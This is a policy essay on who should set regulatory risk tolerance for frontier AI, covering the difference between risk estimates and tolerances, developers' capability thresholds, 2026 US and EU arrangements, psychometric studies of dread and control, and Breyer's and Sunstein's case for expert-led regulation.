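# Whose perceptions of AI risk should set regulatory risk tolerance

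## What a risk tolerance is and who sets it for AI now

Governments permit many technologies that can kill people, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, if their operators keep the danger within limits. To set such a limit, a regulator must estimate how much harm the technology may do and decide how much of that harm to permit. Both questions now arise for artificial intelligence (AI). The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which might help criminals attack critical infrastructure or terrorists acquire biological weapons, and might in time act outside human control. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, a leading developer, warned prospective investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In this report, catastrophic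 AI risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Researchers, company staff and the wider public often disagree about how large the risk from AI is and how much of it people should accept. A government that sets limits therefore has to choose whose judgment to follow, and it can follow different groups on the two questions.

### Estimate and tolerance

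Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A risk estimate is a judgment of fact about those two quantities. A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a decision-maker is willing to permit, which is a judgment of value. (Risk appetite is a narrower idea: how much risk a person or company will take on for the gains it expects.)

Suppose two regulators are each deciding whether to license the same kind of plant. Both estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. That is one expected death a year, and about a 5% chance of the accident over fifty years of operation. The first regulator tolerates a chance of up to 1 in 100 a year and grants the licence. The second tolerates no more than 1 in 10,000 a year and refuses. More research on the plant would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on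 the chance of an accident. They may differ over what the plant's electricity is worth, who should bear the danger, or whether 1,000 deaths in one day are worse than 1,000 deaths spread across a country and a decade.

Now suppose that both regulators tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of the accident a year, but one estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000. The first again refuses the licence and the second grants it. Evidence could settle this dispute, because engineers could test the cooling system or examine the record of similar plants, and one of the estimates would have to change. An outsider who sees only the two decisions cannot tell whether the regulators disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk to tolerate, unless the regulators publish both their estimates and their limits.

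The distinction is less clear in real cases, because someone has to choose which harms to count before anyone can estimate them. But it is still clear enough to show where expertise bears most directly on a decision and where it may not.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A regulator can state its tolerance as a risk threshold, a probability and severity of harm that an activity must not exceed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Many industries use two limits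 like these and require operators whose risk falls between them to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

A risk tolerance for AI might be that a new model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Companies did not appear to have such limits in 2024. Several instead had capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which an AI system's developer must add safeguards or stop. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice working instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers can check for this with model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do.

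Capability is only a stand-in for risk. The harm from a dangerous ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. Laws also use a cruder stand-in, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues think such a figure is useful for identifying models that need a closer look, but not for deciding whether a company may release one.

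Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they limit harm itself, which is what matters to society, and allow the same standard for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that sets a risk threshold in advance also cannot argue later that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Yet the researchers advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A general-purpose technology has too many possible uses for anyone to trace every route to harm, and a strict numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

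Their compromise uses a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a system's ability to actual harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would cross the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company chooses safeguards that should bring the risk back down. Even under this compromise, the risk threshold should inform the decision without determining it.

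They add that regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", which is consistent with their advice to companies because the two concern different tasks. Testing a model's abilities takes access and technical skill, which developers have. Setting the threshold means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing the harms, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. The harms fall largely on people outside the company who had no say in its decision, and a company that profits from a release has a reason to find the risk acceptable. A public authority at least answers to some of those people. A company that picks a capability threshold is also choosing a risk tolerance, even if it never writes the number down.

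### Who sets the limits in late 2026

AI developers set the first limits themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company could express its thresholds as capabilities, risk estimates or something else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all used capabilities, in fields such as biological and chemical weapons, hacking and autonomous action. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Under these frameworks, each company decides what risk is tolerable, and in 2024 none of them gave a probability.

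The EU has built on this practice. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is, in the words of the European Commission, "a voluntary tool", which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the AI Act. Under the fourth commitment of its safety chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree to specify criteria for accepting systemic risk, to determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and to decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. The commitment contains no number and does not specify to whom the risks must be acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as letting the company set the level. However, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, in terms of capabilities, before it faces the decision to release, so that it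 cannot relax its standard when a launch is near.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "morally binding" accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its central statement, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised four layers of control:

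- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour;
- an internal team that checks the monitoring;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors.

The White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire the auditors, who are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that every control works and still have no standing to object that the company intends to take too large a risk. None of the four layers includes a numerical limit, and Basu describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation.

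The US government had already shown that an official could overrule a developer on what risk was tolerable. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were now subject to export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence.

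Anthropic's reply addressed both the estimate and the tolerance. On the estimate, the company said that the government was worried about reported ways around the models' safety controls, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other models. It also objected to the tolerance, saying in a statement carried by the British broadcaster LBC that the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Because the department had disclosed neither its estimate nor its limit, outsiders could not tell how much of the disagreement was about the level of risk and how much was about the level to accept. The administration lifted the restrictions around 1 July, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The public still had no figure for how much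 risk the new safeguards had removed or how much remained.

A more regular procedure has developed alongside this episode, also largely out of public view. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the scheme's threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after the June withdrawal the scheme is voluntary in name only.

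Congress has not yet passed a law that would replace these arrangements. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding standards. The coalition wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were under discussion by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much of the judgment they would move from companies to officials.

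| Bill | Who would test models | Who would decide what is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government, through safety standards and the Commerce Secretary's power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government, which would have to approve an advanced model before its release |
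| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Companies for the most part, with no binding federal safety standards but a government power to block |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three bills. It would also let federal officials require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues mention no numerical limit on risk in any of the bills. If Congress passed one without such a limit, the officials applying it would still have to work out what "dangerous" means.

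### Which experts, and which public

The word "expert" covers people with quite different knowledge. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work and how quickly they are improving, but most have no training in estimating the risk of rare disasters. Safety researchers study how these systems fail or escape control, and many chose the field because they were already worried. Developers' staff can see unreleased models and internal incident reports, but their pay depends on the companies whose products they judge. Risk analysts have methods from aviation, nuclear power and insurance, though these work best where there is a long record of accidents. Regulators have legal authority but often rely on the other groups for technical knowledge. All of this knowledge is relevant to estimating the risk, but it is much less clear that any of it qualifies a person to decide how much risk to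 tolerate.

"The public" is no more uniform. It can mean the majority in an opinion poll, who face no consequences for their answers and may not have thought about the question before. It can mean voters, who choose representatives on many issues at once. It can also mean the people a decision affects, who for catastrophic AI risk include children and foreigners with no vote in the country that sets the limit. Or it can mean an informed panel, a small group of ordinary citizens who hear evidence and discuss it before giving a view. These publics may want different things, so anyone who claims that "the public" would reject a risk needs to specify which one.

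In the technocratic view, regulation should follow experts' estimates of risk and their weighing of costs and benefits. Its defenders argue that lay people misjudge how likely harms are, and that rules based on their fears will direct money and attention to the wrong dangers.

On the democratic view, people who bear a risk should have a say in deciding what is tolerable. Defenders of this view can accept that experts are better at estimating a risk and still deny that this entitles them to decide how much of it other people must live with.

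## Dread, control and consent in public judgments of risk

People often fear a technology more than its death toll would suggest. Researchers since the 1960s have found that lay people respond to features of a hazard other than how likely it is to cause harm, such as whether the people exposed to it chose it and whether it could kill many of them at once. The technocratic view treats the extra fear mainly as a mistake about likelihood, but some of these features might justify a stricter limit even if experts and the public agreed on the expected number of deaths.

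### What people accept in practice

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used national accident records to estimate how much risk the public would tolerate. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the benefits and dangers of technology by trial, error and correction, so the risks people lived with would reveal the risks they were willing to bear. Economists call this method revealed preference.

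Starr estimated each activity's risk of death and its benefit in dollars per person, and plotted one against the other. Voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing fell around one curve and involuntary ones around another. At the same level of benefit, the risk on the voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher, and Starr took this as a sign that the public would accept voluntary risks about that much greater than involuntary ones.

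The well-known figure rested on little data. Otway and Cohen (1975) pointed out in *Revealed Preferences* that the involuntary curve consisted of four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted new curves to the original data. In these fits, accepted risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities, but only the 1.8 power for voluntary ones. Curves that differ so much in steepness cross, and the ratio between them depends on where one measures it. The points themselves were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

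Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative, but they still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk mattered to people. They also doubted the method, because accident records measure how large a risk was rather than how large people thought it was. And driving to work because there is no train doesn't mean that someone has agreed the roads are safe enough.

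### What people say when researchers ask them

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried asking people directly. Their participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, who judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the risk of death and others the benefits, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study and reproduced the scales, which asked whether:

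- people take on the risk voluntarily;
- death comes at once or later;
- the people exposed know the risk precisely;
- science knows the risk precisely;
- a person can avoid harm "by personal skill or diligence";
- the risk is new or old;
- it kills people one at a time or in large numbers;
- people can think about it calmly or feel great dread;
- a mishap is likely to be fatal.

Ratings on many of these scales rose and fell together. Using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding such patterns, the researchers found that two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in the average ratings. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) called them dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people fear it and see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect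 and poorly understood.

The 1978 results fit the distinction between estimating a risk and tolerating it. People gave higher risk ratings to hazards they dreaded (a correlation of 0.64) and to those more likely to be fatal. Involuntariness, control and newness were almost unrelated to these ratings, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08. Yet the two factors, which drew on all nine scales, helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. It seems that people could care whether a hazard was voluntary without thinking that involuntary hazards were deadlier. The replication found a similar gap for handguns, which participants rated as the riskiest of the 30 items even though, on average, they judged the current level of risk from them to be about acceptable.

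In Slovic's article, 15 specialists in risk assessment also rated the same 30 items, and their ratings closely followed the number of deaths each caused in a year. They ranked nuclear power 20th, while the League members ranked it first. Lay people gave fairly sensible estimates of yearly deaths when asked, and they expected few from nuclear power in an ordinary year, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the difference. Slovic concluded that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out.

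That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The instructions told participants to "consider the risk of dying", so an expert who answered with death counts was following them. The same expert might have given weight to consent or catastrophe if asked what a government should permit.

Critics have also questioned how well the two factors explain people's judgments. The samples were small, and the League members were more liberal and more alike than Americans in general. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited a more varied group of 75 people online in 2013. The order of the 30 items had barely changed since 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, and two similar factors again emerged. Other results did not replicate. Dread no longer predicted perceived risk once the researchers took the other scales into account, and people no longer accepted more risk from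 more beneficial activities. They even rated more controllable hazards as riskier, other things being equal, though that estimate could be unreliable because the analysis used nine overlapping scales and only 30 items.

Both studies also averaged the ratings across people before looking for patterns, which hides disagreement. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued that the two factors explain only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individuals think a hazard is. He also suspected that dread may result from perceived risk, since people fear what they already think is dangerous. Defenders can reply that averages suit their purpose, which is to explain why nuclear power worries the public more than X-rays do. But averages are less useful to a regulator who wants to know how many citizens share a concern.

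The scales may not always group the same way either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Fear, fatality and catastrophic impact grouped together for all four hazards, but for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. The same high "dread" score can therefore reflect quite different complaints.

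### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

Suppose that mountain climbing kills 100 people a year in some country, one at a time, and that all of them chose to climb. A dam in the same country has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of collapsing and killing the million people who live below it, none of whom agreed to the risk. The dam's expected toll is also 100 deaths a year. If the country has a million climbers, each climber and each resident below the dam face the same yearly chance of death. Over fifty years, climbing will kill about 5,000 people, while the dam has a 99.5% chance of killing nobody.

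A regulator who counts only expected deaths would treat the two hazards alike. Whether a regulator has good reason to be stricter with the dam depends on which of the dam's qualities we consider.

Whether people chose a risk is a question of fact, though often one of degree. Starr counted driving and commercial flying as involuntary, but participants in the 2013 replication rated both as more voluntary than not. How much weight to give choice is a value judgment. Giving it some weight makes practical sense, because a climber who finds the risk too high can stay at home, while residents have to live with the level the regulator picks. Whether imposing the risk also wrongs them is a separate moral question. This practical argument doesn't support a limit 1,000 times stricter for involuntary risks. The replication's participants tended to see less voluntary activities as more beneficial, and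 they rated electric power as the most beneficial activity and among the least voluntary.

**Control.** On the rating scale, control means that people can protect themselves through skill or care. Whether they can is also a matter of fact, and people can be wrong about it. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers, who on average thought themselves less at risk online than others of the same age and computer expertise. IT workers showed this bias most strongly, and the researchers suggest that technical skill may create an illusion of control. The residents below the dam do lack control, short of moving away. Only the operator or the government can make the dam safer, so they have a stronger duty to act than they have towards climbers. But lack of control alone can't settle how strict the limit should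 be, since patients have little control during surgery and most are glad to leave it to the surgeon.

Dread can alert a regulator to something that matters, such as the number of people who would die together, but a regulator who has already counted that should not count it again because it is frightening. Fear can also be a harm in itself. If people living below a dam sleep badly for years because they fear it will fail, that harm belongs in the assessment even if the dam never fails. Better information might reduce it more cheaply than a stronger dam would.

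**Catastrophic potential.** Any proper risk estimate includes how many people an accident could kill, which is a fact, but whether a million deaths together are worse than a million separate deaths is partly a value judgment. A regulator could express this judgment by raising the number of deaths in each accident to a power greater than one. With a power of one, the dam and climbing both score 100. With a power of 1.2, climbing still scores 100 but the dam scores 1,000,000<sup>1.2</sup> ÷ 10,000, or about 1,585, so it counts as about 16 times worse.

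The objection to such a formula is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die that day. Money spent on the dam because of the extra weight might have saved more lives in the mountains. Other reasons for strictness do not depend on the formula. Losing a million people at once would also destroy hospitals, businesses and public services, causing more deaths later, so the expected tolls would not be equal. Starr's process of trial, error and correction works for climbing, where people can learn from each accident, but it offers little protection against the dam because the first error could kill a million people.

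**Novelty.** The age of a technology matters mainly because risk estimates for new technologies are less reliable. The country can count its dead climbers, but the figure for the dam comes from engineers' calculations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers have missed something and the true yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 100. The expected toll is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,090 deaths a year. An equal chance that the true figure is 1 in a million would lower the expected toll only from 100 to about 90. So novelty can justify more caution without any change in risk tolerance, because the estimate should be higher. That reason weakens as evidence comes in, but it should not weaken merely because people have grown used to the technology, as may have happened with nuclear power. In 1978 nuclear power stood far apart from most other hazards on the unknown factor, and by 2013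 it ranked only tenth of 30.

Who benefits from a hazard and who bears its risks are questions of fact, but whether that division is fair is a question of value. Climbers get both the enjoyment and the danger. The residents below the dam might get cheap electricity, or all the electricity might go to another region. They have consented to neither arrangement, but the second is much less fair. A stricter limit would help, though the government could also compensate the residents or share the electricity with them.

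### Where AI falls on the scales

Researchers have only begun to apply these scales to AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found that familiarity, trust and privacy influence how people see AI's risks, but that there was little systematic research on how those perceptions form. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of US adults, describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", but it takes this description from earlier theory, not from its survey results.

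In April 2025, Carbone and colleagues asked 300 people, about half of whom worked in IT, to rate seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk and on nine scales much like those used in 1978. They averaged five of the scales into a dread score and four into an unknown-risk score.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
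| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI stood out only for unknown risk, where it scored almost a full point above the next hazard. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they answered, and AI had the highest unknown-risk score in every group, including one of mostly IT workers, so a lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain the result. On dread, AI scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale and below malware. Its overall risk score was the second lowest of the seven hazards.

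Participants who dreaded AI more tended to think it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47. Dread accounted for about 22% of the variation in perceived risk between individuals, close to Sjöberg's figure. Perceived risk was almost unrelated to how unfamiliar participants found AI (−0.05).

These averages do not show where AI stands on control or consent separately. The dread score combines control and voluntariness with fear, fatality and the number of people exposed, so a middling result could come from high scores on some of these and low scores on others. The survey defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, such as ChatGPT. It did not cover AI that escapes human control or helps to kill large numbers of people. A 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich suggests that such scenarios are not people's main worry. Its participants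 were more concerned about AI's immediate harms than about a threat to humanity.

The two kinds of harm differ much as climbing and the dam do. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice has usually chosen to use it and can check the answer with a doctor. A catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI, and no skill or care of their own would protect them. The score of 3.94 for generative AI is therefore not evidence that these workers would tolerate a catastrophic risk, though it may be a fair measure of how they saw the chatbots they knew.

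## The argument for deferring to experts

Defenders of the technocratic view think that rules based on public fears, such as the League members' fear of nuclear power, cost lives. Two American legal scholars wrote the best-known statements of the case: Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, and Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

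1. Regulation should reduce harm as far as limited resources allow.
2. To do that, a regulator needs accurate estimates of risk and has to count what each safety measure costs, including any new dangers it creates.
3. Experts estimate risks and weigh these trade-offs better than the public does, and better than politicians who respond to the public.
4. Experts with some insulation from politics should therefore set regulatory priorities and limits.

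### Breyer's and Sunstein's proposals

Breyer's book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) is largely about wasteful spending. Zubler's review (1994), which has the same title, repeats several of its examples. In one, making the soil at a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire safe for children to eat on 245 days a year, rather than 70, cost an extra $9.3 million. The site was a swamp, and no children ate the soil there or were likely to.

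Breyer said agencies had tunnel vision, meaning that they pursued their own tasks past the point where the money would do more good elsewhere. He also complained that they chose which risks to take up largely in response to publicity, and that they spent wildly different amounts to save a life. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion per life saved. If enough measures were as cheap as the cabin rule, $4.2 billion would save about 42,000 people.

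The circle in Breyer's title begins when the public overestimates a risk and Congress responds with strict, poorly designed laws. Scientific uncertainty then makes the agencies' decisions look arbitrary, so people trust them less and demand even stricter laws. Breyer wanted to break the circle with a small central group of civil servants who had worked in several agencies and would have the authority to move effort from small risks to large ones. He modeled the group on the White House office that reviews regulations, but wanted the group to have more power, staff and scientific knowledge. He hoped the group would slowly earn public trust by doing its job well, as the armed forces had.

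In *The Laws of Fear*, an essay on Slovic's psychological work, Sunstein (2001) described a comparison of public and expert views of risk that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made in the late 1980s. Radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites were among the public's greatest worries, but the agency's experts didn't think either deserved a high level of concern. The experts ranked indoor radon high, while the public put it near the bottom. Sunstein attributed much of the gap to lay people's mistakes about the facts and supported Breyer's group of specialists, "subject of course to democratic override".

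In *Risk and Reason* (2002), Sunstein called for "a large role for technocrats". He argued that government should quantify the size of a problem and the costs of solving it, then choose the cheapest tools that work. People could still choose a measure whose costs exceeded its benefits, as long as they knew what they were doing and preferably had a reason. His later book, *Laws of Fear* (2005), went further in at least one respect. According to Braman and colleagues in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), it proposed giving authority to politically insulated experts who would use cost-benefit analysis.

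### How cost-benefit analysis reaches a decision

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a safety measure with the monetary value of the harm it prevents. To value the prevention of deaths, economists ask how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, which they call willingness to pay. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average, and this total is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value from surveys or from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs.

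Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, gives figures that we can use to see how the method works. A proposal to cut the arsenic allowed in US drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost a little over $200 million a year and saved somewhere between 5 and 112 lives. He also cites research that put the value of a statistical life at about $5 million. Leaving out illnesses that do not kill, and rounding the cost to $200 million, the sums are:

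| Lives saved per year | Value of the lives saved | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $25 million | −$175 million |
| 40 | $200 million | 0 |
| 112 | $560 million | +$360 million |

The rule is worth its cost if it saves more than 40 lives a year, but the scientific evidence did not establish whether it would. That threshold depends on the value of a statistical life, and at $10 million it falls to 20 lives a year.

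A regulator who uses this method defines tolerable risk as whatever remains once every measure worth its cost is in place, rather than starting with a risk tolerance. This requires putting a price on lives, which many people find callous. Zubler points out that any safety rule does so implicitly, because it spends some amount to save some number of people and no more. The technocrat can add that the price comes from ordinary people's choices about risk, not from the experts' preferences.

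### Safety measures that cost lives

Cost-benefit analysis also has to count deaths that a safety measure causes. Sunstein calls new or increased hazards of this kind substitute risks. In Breyer's example, rules on sewage disposal that would save one life every five years encouraged operators to burn the waste, which would cause two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten for each life saved. Another case began in 1990, when Congress required cleaner petrol in heavily polluted US cities. Most companies complied by adding MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and reached drinking water in at least 41 states. In 1999 the EPA asked Congress to phase it out.

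Nuclear power is the example with the largest claimed death toll. Sunstein argues that a country that bans it will probably burn more fossil fuel, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), includes the finding about cold weather but not the comparison. The comparison depends on whether deaths from the evacuation count as deaths from the accident, since the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did.

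One estimate for the 1986 Chernobyl accident is much larger. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports that economists calculated that the accident led the world to build 389 fewer nuclear plants over 38 years, and that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to the resulting air pollution. The economists assumed that construction would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend. That is doubtful for the United States, which accounts for 141 million of the lost years. Shrader-Frechette (2003), in a review of *Risk and Reason*, noted that American orders for new plants had stopped in the 1970s, years before the accident, partly because nuclear electricity was expensive.

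Some economists argue that any expensive rule causes deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people die younger. Sunstein cites two estimates, one death per $7.25 million spent and one per $15 million. On these figures, the arsenic rule would have killed between 13 and 28 people a year, which is more than the lowest estimate of the lives it would have saved and far fewer than the highest. Sunstein endorses neither figure, and Shrader-Frechette objects that he had no controlled or statistical evidence that regulation generally makes people poorer. Rich countries have longer life expectancies, but this doesn't show that the cost of a particular water filter shortens anyone's life.

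The sewage and MTBE cases show that a regulator should look for harm on both sides of a decision, but not that governments regulate too much. As Sunstein acknowledges, safety measures can also reduce risks they were not aimed at, so an analysis that counted only the unwelcome side effects would be biased against regulation.

### How well experts estimate risk

A government should defer to experts on a risk estimate if they are more accurate than anyone else it could ask. They usually are when outcomes are frequent and well recorded. Aviation engineers can check their figures against millions of flights, and insurers lose money when their estimates are poor.

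Experts have a worse record at predicting rare failures of new systems. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was close, but an outsider in 1985 would have had trouble knowing which group to believe. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of political and economic forecasts by 284 experts, who on average did no better than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

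Shrader-Frechette makes a similar objection to Sunstein. She cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that experts without data on how often something happens are as likely to misjudge a risk as lay people. She adds that risk analyses are typically wrong by a factor of 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that the uncertainty about radiation from a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada was larger still. She takes this as a sign that public fear of the store might not be irrational. But if an estimate is that uncertain, the true dose could be far below it as well as far above. The experts' uncertainty also gives us no reason to think that the public's guess is better.

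Lay people judge risks fairly well in some settings. Zubler cites evidence that workers' beliefs about the dangers of their jobs are relatively accurate, probably because they see accidents and near misses themselves. Both experts and lay people seem to need this kind of feedback. Without it, experts still understand how a system works, which helps them rule out some mistakes but may not produce a reliable probability.

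### Whether the best estimators should also set the limit

Breyer and Sunstein need a separate argument for giving experts authority over the limit on risk, because skill at estimating risks and spotting trade-offs doesn't by itself justify that authority. Engineers who know a dam's exact chance of collapse have no special knowledge of whether the people below it should accept that chance so that another region can have cheap electricity.

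Shrader-Frechette thinks the first problem is the aim of reducing total harm. *Risk and Reason* lists about 300,000 American deaths a year from poor diet and inactivity and 60,000 from toxic agents. A regulator who counts only deaths might put diet first. She replies that people have a right to choose what they eat, but a factory has no right to expose its neighbours to poison just because their diet is more dangerous. She considers cost-benefit analysis necessary for good policy but not sufficient.

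Even the prices in the analysis depend on whether people have a right to safety. Using willingness to pay assumes that they must buy it. If they already have a right to it, it is better to ask how much someone would have to pay them to accept the risk, which is usually a higher amount. Economists can measure both amounts, but their training does not qualify them to choose between them.

Zubler raises a different problem with Breyer's proposal. Breyer wrote that someone reading a drug label does not want a warning about probabilities and just "wants to know what to do". But two patients who understand the same warning may reasonably make different choices, because one minds the side effects more. Giving them the information lets both get what they want. This works well for medicines, but it doesn't work at all for dams or catastrophic AI risk, where everyone has to live with the same limit.

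A technocrat's best reply is that elected bodies can set the risk tolerance and experts can apply it. A legislature might decide that the yearly chance of a given accident must stay below 1 in 10,000, or set the value of a statistical life that every agency must use. Specialists would then work out which activities meet the standard. Breyer, whose views Joe Biden called "presumptuous and elitist" when Biden was a senator, had something like this in mind. He argues in his book that a central group would replace many separate decisions with a few policy choices and publish the criteria behind them, so Congress could more easily see what the government was doing and change it.

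I think this reply largely succeeds, but at a price.

Experts who apply a tolerance set by others no longer set limits themselves, so the fourth step of the argument becomes a weaker claim. This division of labour also requires legislators to state a limit, which none of the three frontier AI bills appears to do.

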